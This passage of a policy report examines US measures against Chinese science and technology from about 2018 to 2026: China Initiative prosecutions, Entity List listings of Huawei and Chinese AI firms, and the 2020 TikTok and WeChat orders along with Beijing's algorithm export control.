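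The Justice Department argued that such concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). An incomplete form is weak evidence of spying, although funders have good reasons to ask about foreign jobs, since they need to know who else is paying a scientist and for what.

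Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, had contracts with a university in Beijing that paid about $4,700 a month. The FBI first suspected him of economic espionage, which proved unfounded. Congress bars NASA from spending money on collaboration with China, and prosecutors charged Hu with defrauding the agency by hiding the job. Thomas reports that Hu had told his NASA contacts about his Chinese collaborations, and that they and university officials had deleted the references from his application. A jury failed to agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. By then the university had fired him because Hu, a Canadian, could not renew his work permit after his arrest.

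Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over omissions in a grant application. A year later, prosecutors decided they could no longer prove their case after learning more about whether the omissions would have mattered to the funder, according to the *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2022).

The case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was much stronger. Lieber had signed a contract under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme for recruiting scientists from abroad. The contract offered him up to $50,000 a month and about $1.5 million for joint research in Wuhan. He denied his involvement to federal investigators and did not declare the income. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on six counts of false statements, false tax returns and unreported bank accounts, none of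 them for espionage, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023). He spent two days in prison and six months confined to his home.

Lieber moved to China in April 2025 and now runs a state-funded laboratory in Shenzhen that works on connecting electronics to the brain. In a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026), a former general counsel of the National Security Agency called him "Exhibit A" for why American legal tools are inadequate. One could also conclude that prosecution is a poor way to keep knowledge in the United States, since a convicted scientist can take it abroad after the sentence ends.

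### Was the programme finding spies?

In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published its own database of the programme's prosecutions, covering 77 cases and at least 150 defendants. The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports that about three-quarters of the cases had not led to convictions and that the focus had moved from espionage to research integrity, mostly disclosure issues. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

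The conviction figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were hackers in China whom no American court could reach. The department defended its record by pointing to its espionage and hacking cases. But it had never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, and it deleted 39 defendants from its online list after the magazine asked for comment.

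Comparing how often cases fail reveals more about bias than the share of defendants with Chinese heritage, since a programme about China will probably investigate many people with ties there. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, their cases should fail about equally often for each group. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of charges under the Economic Espionage Act, found differences suggesting that the Justice Department prosecuted innocent Asian defendants far more often than innocent people of other races. But the study could not rule out that real differences in offending explained some of the disparity in who faced charges.

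The best argument for the programme is that the theft was real. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 incidents, 74 per cent of them from 2010 or later, though part of the increase may come from greater openness about such cases. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) treats hacking, theft by employees and collaboration that disguises technology transfer as parts of one system. On that view, a programme that pursued only obvious spies would miss much of the problem.

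That view supports scrutiny of collaborations, but not necessarily criminal charges over forms. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported that Emily Weinstein, an analyst at CSET, proposed separating research-integrity cases from espionage cases. The government could then have pursued people like Xu just as hard.

On 23 February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen 2022), he maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the Justice Department, but conceded that grouping cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country. Scientists had also complained of a chilling atmosphere. The department's national-security lawyers would now supervise academic cases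 and weigh whether the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether it affected national or economic security. Scientists who corrected their own omissions would be less likely to face charges.

*The China Initiative must end*, an editorial published the next day, complained that the department had retired the name but was not winding down any of its 2,000 open cases. Espionage prosecutions continued without a special programme. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking files about the company's AI computing systems.

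The China Initiative was a securitizing move that partly failed. Sessions described a grave threat, but prosecutors still had to prove each defendant's guilt to judges and juries, and in several cases they couldn't.

### Measures that needed no jury

On 29 May 2020, President Trump signed a proclamation barring entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers who had ties to an institution that supported military–civil fusion. The government could refuse a visa because of these ties without proving anything else about the student. The rule did not apply to undergraduates. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas, and CSET later estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. The government did not publish a full list of the institutions, so some applicants could not tell whether the rule applied to them. President Biden kept the rule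 when he ended the China Initiative.

Private organizations sometimes went further than the law required. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes many of the main journals in computing. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, IEEE told its editors not to let Huawei employees review unpublished papers. Chinese scientists protested, and a Peking University professor resigned from two of its editorial boards. IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

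Some universities were cautious for longer. According to Thomas, the president of the American Physical Society wrote in 2021 that administrators were advising some professors to stop working with Chinese colleagues simply to avoid scrutiny. Such advice does not appear in court records, so one has to look for its effects in what scientists did.

### Did scientists leave?

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the addresses on scientific papers to identify authors with Chinese surnames who had first published from the United States and later from another country. The final version, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023, counted 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

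The most quoted result is that departures rose by 75 per cent after 2018. Stanford SCCEI presents this as an effect of the China Initiative, but the study described the rise only as "coinciding with" the launch, as Chemistry World noted. Departures had been growing for years. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times as high in most fields. China was also offering money, prestige and good laboratories. The study had no comparison group, such as Indian-born scientists, to show how many people would have left anyway. The programme probably pushed some scientists out, but these figures can't show how many.

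Song-Chun Zhu, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, was among those who left. He now heads an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
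- 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 per cent of those who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to consider avoiding federal grants. These figures are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole, because the survey was not a random sample and frightened people had more reason to answer it. It was carried out for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest, and prosecutors dropped his case during the survey. Respondents who considered leaving would not necessarily leave, and 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. But even if the true figures were half as high, many scientists would have been afraid.

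### Did their work suffer?

The best evidence on research output comes from medicine. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, urged universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of these cases concerned China.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied a much larger group than those under investigation. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. This table shows the average number of citations to the papers that a scientist published in a year:

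| Earlier co-authors | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Only in other countries | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

Citations fell for both groups because newer papers had had less time to collect them, but they fell further for scientists with Chinese co-authors. After adjusting for earlier productivity and for whether the scientists were of Asian origin, Jia and colleagues put the extra decline at about 10 per cent. The number of medical papers fell by only about 2 per cent, so these scientists were publishing almost as much but with less influence. Other researchers may have avoided citing them, or their work may have been worse, but Jia and colleagues could not tell which.

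The pandemic could explain some of the gap, because China kept its borders nearly closed for longer than most countries, which would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more. Jia and colleagues reply that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. This answer is good but not decisive, because papers from 2019 collected many of their citations during the pandemic. A better argument is that the decline was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money, a pattern that fear of losing NIH grants would produce but border closures alone would not obviously produce.

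Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, even though few were under investigation themselves. Some had relied on laboratories and equipment in China, or had recruited students through their partners there. *Pandora's Box* reports that a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had the "unintended consequences" of creating a difficult climate for Asian colleagues.

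### Fewer joint papers, or just slower growth?

Joint research was growing fast before the China Initiative. According to *‘All things are in flux’*, scientists in the two countries wrote 2,122 papers together across all fields in 1996 and 55,382 in 2018. By 2018 nearly 44 per cent of China's internationally co-authored papers had an American author.

The number of joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, growing by about 13 per cent a year on average, but growth slowed to 2.1 per cent in the last year of that period. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites these AI Index figures as evidence of a "significant contraction" caused partly by political tension. However, the number of papers was still rising, and the slowdown came during the pandemic, when researchers could hardly travel.

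Many reports of decline measure joint papers as a share of a country's output, which can fall while the number of joint papers grows. Suppose Chinese researchers write 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them with Americans, and a few years later write 2,000, 150 of them with Americans. The number of joint papers has grown by half, but their share of Chinese papers has fallen from 10 to 7.5 per cent. Something like this seems to have happened. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers almost 500,000 papers up to 2021, found that China's rate of collaboration with the United States had slipped slightly since 2017, while the American rate with China had trended upward.

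*The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2022 the internationally co-authored share of Chinese papers fell in all 20 fields it examined. It fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. If security policy had been the main cause, the share should have fallen much more in engineering than in psychology. The pattern is further evidence that China's own growth lowered the share.

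In medicine, by contrast, joint papers with China began to fall as a share of American papers after 2019, according to Jia and colleagues. Policy and the pandemic are both likely causes. Rapid growth in China's domestic research cannot explain the decline, because Chinese papers without American authors aren't counted.

It would be a loss if AI followed the same path. *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (AlShebli et al., 2024) matched joint papers with comparable papers from each country and found that the joint ones had more impact. Some of the difference may be because stronger researchers are more likely to find partners abroad. In the medical data, the scientists with Chinese co-authors already had more than three times as many citations as the others before the investigations. But joint work was never the main source of China's progress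 in AI. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese authors wrote more than 70 per cent of the country's AI papers without foreign partners, and that less than 12 per cent had American co-authors.

### Joint research in 2025 and 2026

Republicans have tried to revive the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to re-create it under a new name, but the Senate did not take it up. House members tried again in 2025 through the Justice Department's budget, and neither attempt had succeeded by early 2026. Visa policy has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but by August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

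In December 2024 the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, for another five years. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and adds rules on data sharing and protections for researchers' safety. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also does not govern universities and companies, which do most AI research, so most joint work in the field falls outside it.

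Joint research continues on a small scale. Wired counted 141 papers with authors from both countries among the 5,290 at the 2025 NeurIPS conference (2.7 per cent), compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) a year earlier. China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, and some of the joint papers are about AI safety. But Americans working without foreign co-authors still do most of the research on that subject.

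## The Entity List and Chinese AI companies, 2019–2021

US officials could act against a Chinese company more easily through the Entity List than through the China Initiative, in which prosecutors had to convince juries. The list names foreign organizations to which nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, publishes it. Between May 2019 and April 2021, BIS added Huawei, all four of the computer-vision start-ups known in China as the "AI dragons", and China's largest chip manufacturer.

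### How a listing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lays down the procedure:

1. Any agency on the End-User Review Committee can propose a company. The members are the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury.
2. The committee votes within 30 days unless every member agrees to wait. A majority is enough to add a company. An agency that loses can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president.
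3. BIS publishes the entry, often with immediate effect. Congress has exempted these rules from the usual duty to invite public comment first.
4. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but this takes a unanimous vote.

One agency can keep a company on the Entity List unless a higher body overrules it. Ben-Gurion University in Israel was on the list from February 1997 to December 2020.

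The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the one a prosecutor must meet. The published reasons are often only a sentence or two long, and "foreign policy interests" can cover almost anything the government objects to abroad.

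For most of the companies discussed here, the licence requirement covered every item under BIS's authority, so sellers needed a licence even to supply an American office computer, which an unlisted Chinese firm could buy without one. BIS also usually applies a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse the licence unless the seller persuades them to grant it.

Much remains legal, however. The list restricts sales to a company but not purchases from it, so American shops could keep selling a listed firm's cameras or drones (a separate law bars federal agencies from buying some of them). The rules don't cover published open-source code, so engineers at a listed AI company could use Google's and Facebook's free machine-learning software. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts some technology that companies share while writing technical standards. Joint research is legal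 if it transfers nothing controlled, though a listing can make a partner nervous. After the US listed SenseTime, an AI company, MIT reviewed a joint project with it, according to WorldECR (2019).

### Huawei and the factory in Taiwan

On 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, to the Entity List, along with 68 affiliates in 26 destinations. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran and deceiving investigators. This official reason had nothing to do with AI or with spying through phone networks. BIS listed the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions.

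The listing left many foreign-made goods unrestricted, because goods made outside the United States usually fell under BIS's authority only if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of their value. Within weeks, the American memory-chip maker Micron decided it could lawfully resume some shipments. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made Huawei's best chips, continued to produce them.

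BIS partly closed this loophole on 15 May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Suppose Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, designs a phone processor in Shenzhen, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a production line that includes an essential American machine. Under the new rule, TSMC would need a US licence to send the chip to Huawei, even if it contained no American parts and never entered the United States. The Federal Register (2020) gives a similar example. The rule allowed TSMC to finish chips already in production if it shipped them before 14 September.

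The rule covered only items based on Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. On 17 August BIS extended it to any foreign-made item produced with the specified US technology if a listed Huawei company was a party to the deal or the item would go into a Huawei product. The Commerce Department (2020) said the aim was to restrict foreign chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips". BIS also added 38 more affiliates, many of them cloud-computing businesses, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to 153.

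TSMC complied because it could not run its factories without American machines, spare parts and software, and BIS could have cut these off. It also had more sales to lose in North America, where customers provided about 60 per cent of its revenue in 2019, than at Huawei, which provided about 14 per cent. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and did not plan to ship to Huawei after the deadline (Caixin Global, 2020).

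The 2019 listing followed an established procedure, but the 2020 rule comes closer to what securitization theory calls exceptional measures. Under it, the United States claimed authority over what a Taiwanese factory could sell to one Chinese company. The justification was also much broader than the earlier charge of doing business with Iran. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said that Huawei sought advanced chips to fulfil the "policy objectives of the Chinese Communist Party".

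### The AI listings

BIS gave human-rights reasons for some of its listings of AI, chip and computing companies, and military reasons for others:

| In force | Main names | Official ground |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek, Hikvision, Dahua | Human rights in Xinjiang |
| June 2020 | CloudWalk, NetPosa, SenseNets, Intellifusion, IS'Vision | Human rights in Xinjiang |
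| June 2020 | Qihoo 360, CloudMinds, Harbin Institute of Technology | Military procurement |
| December 2020 | SMIC | Links to the Chinese military |
| December 2020 | DJI | Human rights |
| April 2021 | Seven supercomputing organizations | Military and weapons programmes |

The October 2019 rule covered eight companies and 20 Xinjiang police bureaus and related bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that all 28 had been implicated in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time BIS had used the list against companies over human-rights abuses that did not otherwise involve US-controlled items.

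BIS announced two groups in May 2020 and listed them on 5 June. The first group, of nine organizations, again concerned Xinjiang, and the charges in the Federal Register (2020) now included forced labour. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) added the other 24 on military grounds, though the accusations against them varied a lot. BIS said that Harbin Institute of Technology had sought American technology for Chinese missiles. It accused Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, and CloudMinds, a robotics company, only of posing a significant risk of buying goods for military use.

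In December 2020, BIS listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, citing military–civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the military industry. SMIC denied military ties. BIS restricted SMIC less tightly than Huawei, applying the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, which were then among the most advanced. Few items meet that condition because most chip-making machines can produce both older and newer chips.

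The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Entry* (2020), listed the drone maker DJI and three other companies for abusive genetic collection or high-technology surveillance, "and/or" for exports that helped repressive governments. This wording does not specify which of these BIS thought DJI had done.

On 8 April 2021 the Biden administration added seven supercomputing organizations to the Entity List, including the chip designer Phytium and national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. BIS said they built supercomputers used by the Chinese military or in weapons programmes.

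### The evidence from Xinjiang

From 2017 the Chinese authorities detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang, north-west China, and kept many others under intense surveillance. China calls the camps vocational training centres and denies abuses.

Several investigations had already described the technology when BIS acted:

- Human Rights Watch took apart a phone app that Xinjiang police used to record personal details and decide whom to investigate. Suspicious behaviour included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door.
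- IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, found that Hikvision and Dahua had won more than $1 billion of government-backed projects in Xinjiang. One Hikvision contract included cameras at 967 mosques.
- A Dutch researcher found that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet. It held identity-card numbers and recent locations for more than 2.5 million people, apparently in Xinjiang.
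- The New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city far from Xinjiang, had run software 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. It named SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk among the companies behind such software.

This evidence is strong for Hikvision and Dahua, which had signed the contracts, and for SenseNets, which held the data. It is weaker for Megvii. Human Rights Watch first linked Megvii to the police app because the app contained Megvii's code, then corrected the report after finding that the code did not work and that Megvii seemed not to have helped build the app. Megvii said that Xinjiang had provided about 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. But the Times report about software for picking out Uyghurs concerned police outside Xinjiang, which these figures don't cover.

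SenseTime also denied wrongdoing and had sold its stake in a Xinjiang security venture before the listing. A law firm hired by Hikvision concluded that the company did not intend to abuse human rights when it entered five projects in Xinjiang. This is a narrow defence, because a company can supply a police state without intending harm.

Despite these differences, the notice accused all eight companies in the same words. The evidence probably met the low standard of "reasonable cause" for most of them, but outsiders can't verify this for each company.

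### The investment ban on SenseTime

Export controls don't stop Americans from owning a company's shares. On 10 December 2021, the Treasury put SenseTime on a separate list of "Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies", whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy. Despite the list's name, the Treasury based its decision on surveillance, saying that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software for recognizing a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusation unfounded. The Treasury added Megvii, Yitu, CloudWalk and DJI to the list six days later.

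SenseTime postponed an imminent share sale in Hong Kong, excluded American investors, brought in more money from Chinese state-backed funds and listed on 30 December. It raised about $740 million, close to the roughly $770 million it had originally sought. The ban affected SenseTime's ownership more than its funding, and may have tied the company more closely to the Chinese state.

### Did the listings hurt?

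The contrast between Huawei and the AI companies is striking. The phone figures below are estimates by the market researchers IDC and Omdia, and the revenues come from the companies' own accounts:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phones shipped (millions) | 206 | 241 | 189 | 35 |
| Hikvision revenue (billion yuan) | 49.8 | 57.7 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| SenseTime revenue (billion yuan) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

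Huawei's phone shipments rose in 2019, the year the United States added it to the Entity List. Because of the listing, Huawei lost Google's apps on new phones, which hurt sales abroad, but Chinese customers bought more of its phones. Shipments collapsed only after the foreign direct product rule cut off its chip supply. Huawei's sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020 explains part of the fall. But Honor shipped only about 40 million phones in 2021, and together the two companies shipped less than half as many that year as Huawei had in 2020.

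The United States tightened its blacklist in stages, which gave the targeted companies time to stockpile. Huawei's inventories reached 167 billion yuan by the end of 2019, 73 per cent more than a year earlier, and Hikvision's roughly doubled over the same year. Huawei would have declined sooner without its stockpiles.

SenseTime and Hikvision kept growing, though they might have grown faster if they had not been put on the Entity List. Much of what they sold was software and cameras for Chinese customers, and they could often find other suppliers. The 2020 rule for Huawei did not apply to them, so they had easier access to foreign-made parts than Huawei did. The effect on fundraising may have been larger. Megvii let its application to go public in Hong Kong lapse in February 2020, after the exchange asked for more information.

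Licences also weakened the restrictions. Documents released by a House committee show that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and $42 billion for SMIC's. Actual sales may have been much smaller, because a licence only permits a sale. By 2022, analysts had found a SMIC chip made with a 7-nanometre process, more advanced than the 10-nanometre threshold BIS had set.

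Enforcement abroad also depended on what manufacturers knew about their customers. In October 2024, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, according to a Taiwanese official quoted by Fortune (2024). TSMC stopped supplying that customer and told the US and Taiwanese authorities. Huawei denied the allegations.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

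Using subsidiaries was the simplest way for a listed company to get around the controls. The Treasury's main sanctions list automatically covers any company at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS's lists historically did not, as the law firm Fenwick explains. BIS had to name each subsidiary, which is why Huawei has more than 150 entries. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that SenseTime had used unlisted subsidiaries to buy restricted components, and that iFlytek had rented access to advanced Nvidia chips it couldn't buy.

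In September 2025 BIS adopted an affiliates rule to close this gap. The rule covers any company in which listed entities together own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a start-up and another owned 25 per cent, the start-up would face the same restrictions without BIS naming it.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a meeting between Trump and Xi. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. China responded in kind by keeping its export controls on 16 American entities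 on hold for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of December 2026, therefore, an unlisted subsidiary of SenseTime still doesn't face Entity List restrictions merely because SenseTime owns it.

### Human rights or competition?

Critics, including the Chinese government, objected that the United States was using human rights as a pretext to hold back a competitor. They could point to the timing, since BIS announced the October 2019 listings three days before trade talks in Washington, though officials denied a connection. Trump had said in May 2019 that Huawei might become part of a trade deal. In June 2020 he told Axios that he had held off on further sanctions over Xinjiang because he was in the middle of trade negotiations.

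Ross gave a straightforward human-rights argument for the 2019 listings. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* quotes him as saying that American technology should not help "repress defenseless minority populations". But he said of SMIC that China must not use its "national champion" to raise its technological level in support of its military, according to Fierce Sensors' *Chinese chip giant SMIC and global drone leader DJI*. Military and industrial aims are very hard to separate in SMIC's case because the same advanced chips serve both.

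Some of the published reasons were unconvincing. BIS listed NucTech, which competes with American makers of cargo scanners, on the grounds that its equipment performed too poorly to catch nuclear smugglers. Performing worse than competitors is an unusual reason to put a company on a security blacklist.

The surveillance was real even if the motives for the listings were mixed. Competition also can't explain why BIS listed 20 police bodies, which don't compete with American companies, though they probably bought little from the United States.

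The more serious problem is that a company listed for its conduct should be able to get off the Entity List by changing that conduct, but one listed to slow China's progress can do nothing except become less capable. If SenseTime can't tell why it was listed, the listing gives it little reason to drop its police customers, who may be among the few it can rely on.

Listing a company on human-rights grounds can change its behavior. BIS listed the Canadian company Sandvine in February 2024 for supplying internet surveillance and censorship tools, and removed it eight months later, after it had begun to leave repressive countries and change its business. But BIS also listed a Chinese police forensic institute in June 2020 on human-rights grounds related to Xinjiang, and removed it in November 2023 because the Biden administration wanted China's help against fentanyl, rather than because conditions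 in Xinjiang had changed.

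## TikTok, WeChat and China's control on recommendation algorithms, 2020–2021

The Entity List limits what a Chinese company can buy, but it doesn't stop Americans from using the company's products. In August 2020 President Trump tried to ban two Chinese apps: TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, and WeChat, Tencent's app for messaging, social media and payments. The Chinese government responded with its own export control on the kind of algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos.

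### What officials feared, and what they could show

In his TikTok order, Trump said the Chinese Communist Party might obtain Americans' location data and search histories and use them to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies. He also said the app might influence its audience by censoring topics the Party disliked or spreading disinformation.

Some evidence was already public:

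- China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so ByteDance might have been unable to refuse a request for data.
- In 2019 the Guardian published leaked guidelines telling TikTok's moderators to suppress videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already retired them.
- In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal found that TikTok's Android app had collected a device identifier against Google's rules, until November 2019.
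- Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, found in May 2020 that WeChat analysed files sent between users outside China and used the results to censor users inside it.

The last finding, about WeChat, was the most direct. None of the findings showed that the Chinese state had obtained Americans' TikTok data. The New York Times reported that CIA analysts thought this was possible but had no evidence that it had happened.

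Trump's order hedged heavily, with words such as "reportedly" and "potentially", yet it also declared, "These risks are real." As support, it cited the Indian government's ban on TikTok and the US armed forces' ban on the app on official phones. India had acted two weeks after a deadly border clash with Chinese troops. Several bans can look like independent confirmation of a threat even when they all rest on the same inference about Chinese law.

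### How the algorithm learns

TikTok fills its main feed by predicting how a user will react to videos, and whom she follows has little effect. The software picks candidates from an enormous stock of videos, scores each by the predicted reaction, and shows the ones with the highest scores. It then records whether she finishes the video, watches it again, likes it or swipes away after a second, and adjusts its predictions. Because the videos are short, half an hour of viewing can produce a hundred or more of these observations. The software also uses data from other users, so if people who finished the same cooking videos as she did tended to enjoy fishing videos, she will probably see some of those too.

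An internal document obtained by the New York Times in 2021 gave a simplified formula for the score. The software multiplies the predicted chance of each reaction by the value the company places on that reaction, then adds the results. Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and each second watched 0.1. (These weights and the predictions below are invented.)

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Seconds watched | Score | Score if a comment is worth 10 |
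|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street protest | 8% | 4% | 18 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Dance | 12% | 1% | 18 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Halving the weight that a recommendation algorithm gives to comments could move a dance video above a protest video that had ranked first. The change would look like ordinary tuning because the code would not mention politics, and outsiders would struggle to notice it because every user sees a different feed. Storing American users' data in the United States would not solve this problem, because whoever sets the weights could still shape what people see.

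The algorithm also accounted for much of TikTok's value to a buyer. Without it, the new owner would get a well-known brand and a large audience, but probably a worse feed.

### The orders and Beijing's reply

Trump signed the TikTok and WeChat orders on 6 August, the day after the State Department expanded its Clean Network campaign against Chinese technology. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. WilmerHale's *New Executive Orders Target Chinese Apps* (2020) explained that neither order took effect at once. The commerce secretary had 45 days, until 20 September, to decide which transactions they covered.

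On 14 August Trump signed a separate order under the law on foreign investment, giving ByteDance 90 days to sell TikTok's US business. The order concerned ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers that it had merged into TikTok. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (2020), the government's foreign-investment committee would then have up to 90 days to verify the sale. Microsoft was already negotiating to buy the business.

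Two weeks later, on 28 August, China's commerce and science ministries revised their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. The revision, the first since 2008, added personalized recommendation based on data analysis to the restricted section. ByteDance would now need a licence to hand its algorithm to a foreign buyer, though the ministries did not ban a sale. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, promptly told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should consider suspending its talks. ByteDance said it would comply with the rules.

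The commerce ministry denied targeting any particular company, but the timing makes this hard to believe. Beijing had acquired a veto over the most valuable part of the deal without naming TikTok, and before its broader Export Control Law passed in October.

ByteDance rejected Microsoft's bid in mid-September. On 19 September Trump endorsed a different deal, in which Oracle would take 12.5 per cent of a new company, TikTok Global, and Walmart 7.5 per cent. Oracle would store American users' data and could inspect the source code, but ByteDance would not transfer the algorithm.

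The parties to the TikTok Global deal, which never closed, disagreed about who would own the 80 per cent not going to Oracle and Walmart. ByteDance said it would keep those shares, while Oracle said they would go to ByteDance's investors. American investors held roughly 40 per cent of ByteDance, so if ByteDance kept the shares, they would indirectly own about 32 per cent of TikTok Global. With Oracle's and Walmart's 20 per cent, the American share would come to about 52 per cent, and the company could be called majority American even though ByteDance, a Beijing firm, controlled it.

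### Why the courts blocked the bans

The Commerce Department announced on 18 September 2020 that app stores would have to stop offering TikTok and WeChat on 20 September. It also banned the technical services that kept WeChat running, and scheduled a similar ban for TikTok to begin on 12 November.

A group of WeChat users, rather than Tencent, sued in San Francisco. Hours before the ban was to begin, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler suspended it because the users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. Many Chinese Americans had no practical substitute for WeChat because their relatives used it and China blocks most foreign messaging services. Even a restriction that does not target the content of speech cannot burden far more speech than necessary, and the government had narrower options, such as banning the app from official phones. Beeler accepted that China posed real security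 concerns but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them.

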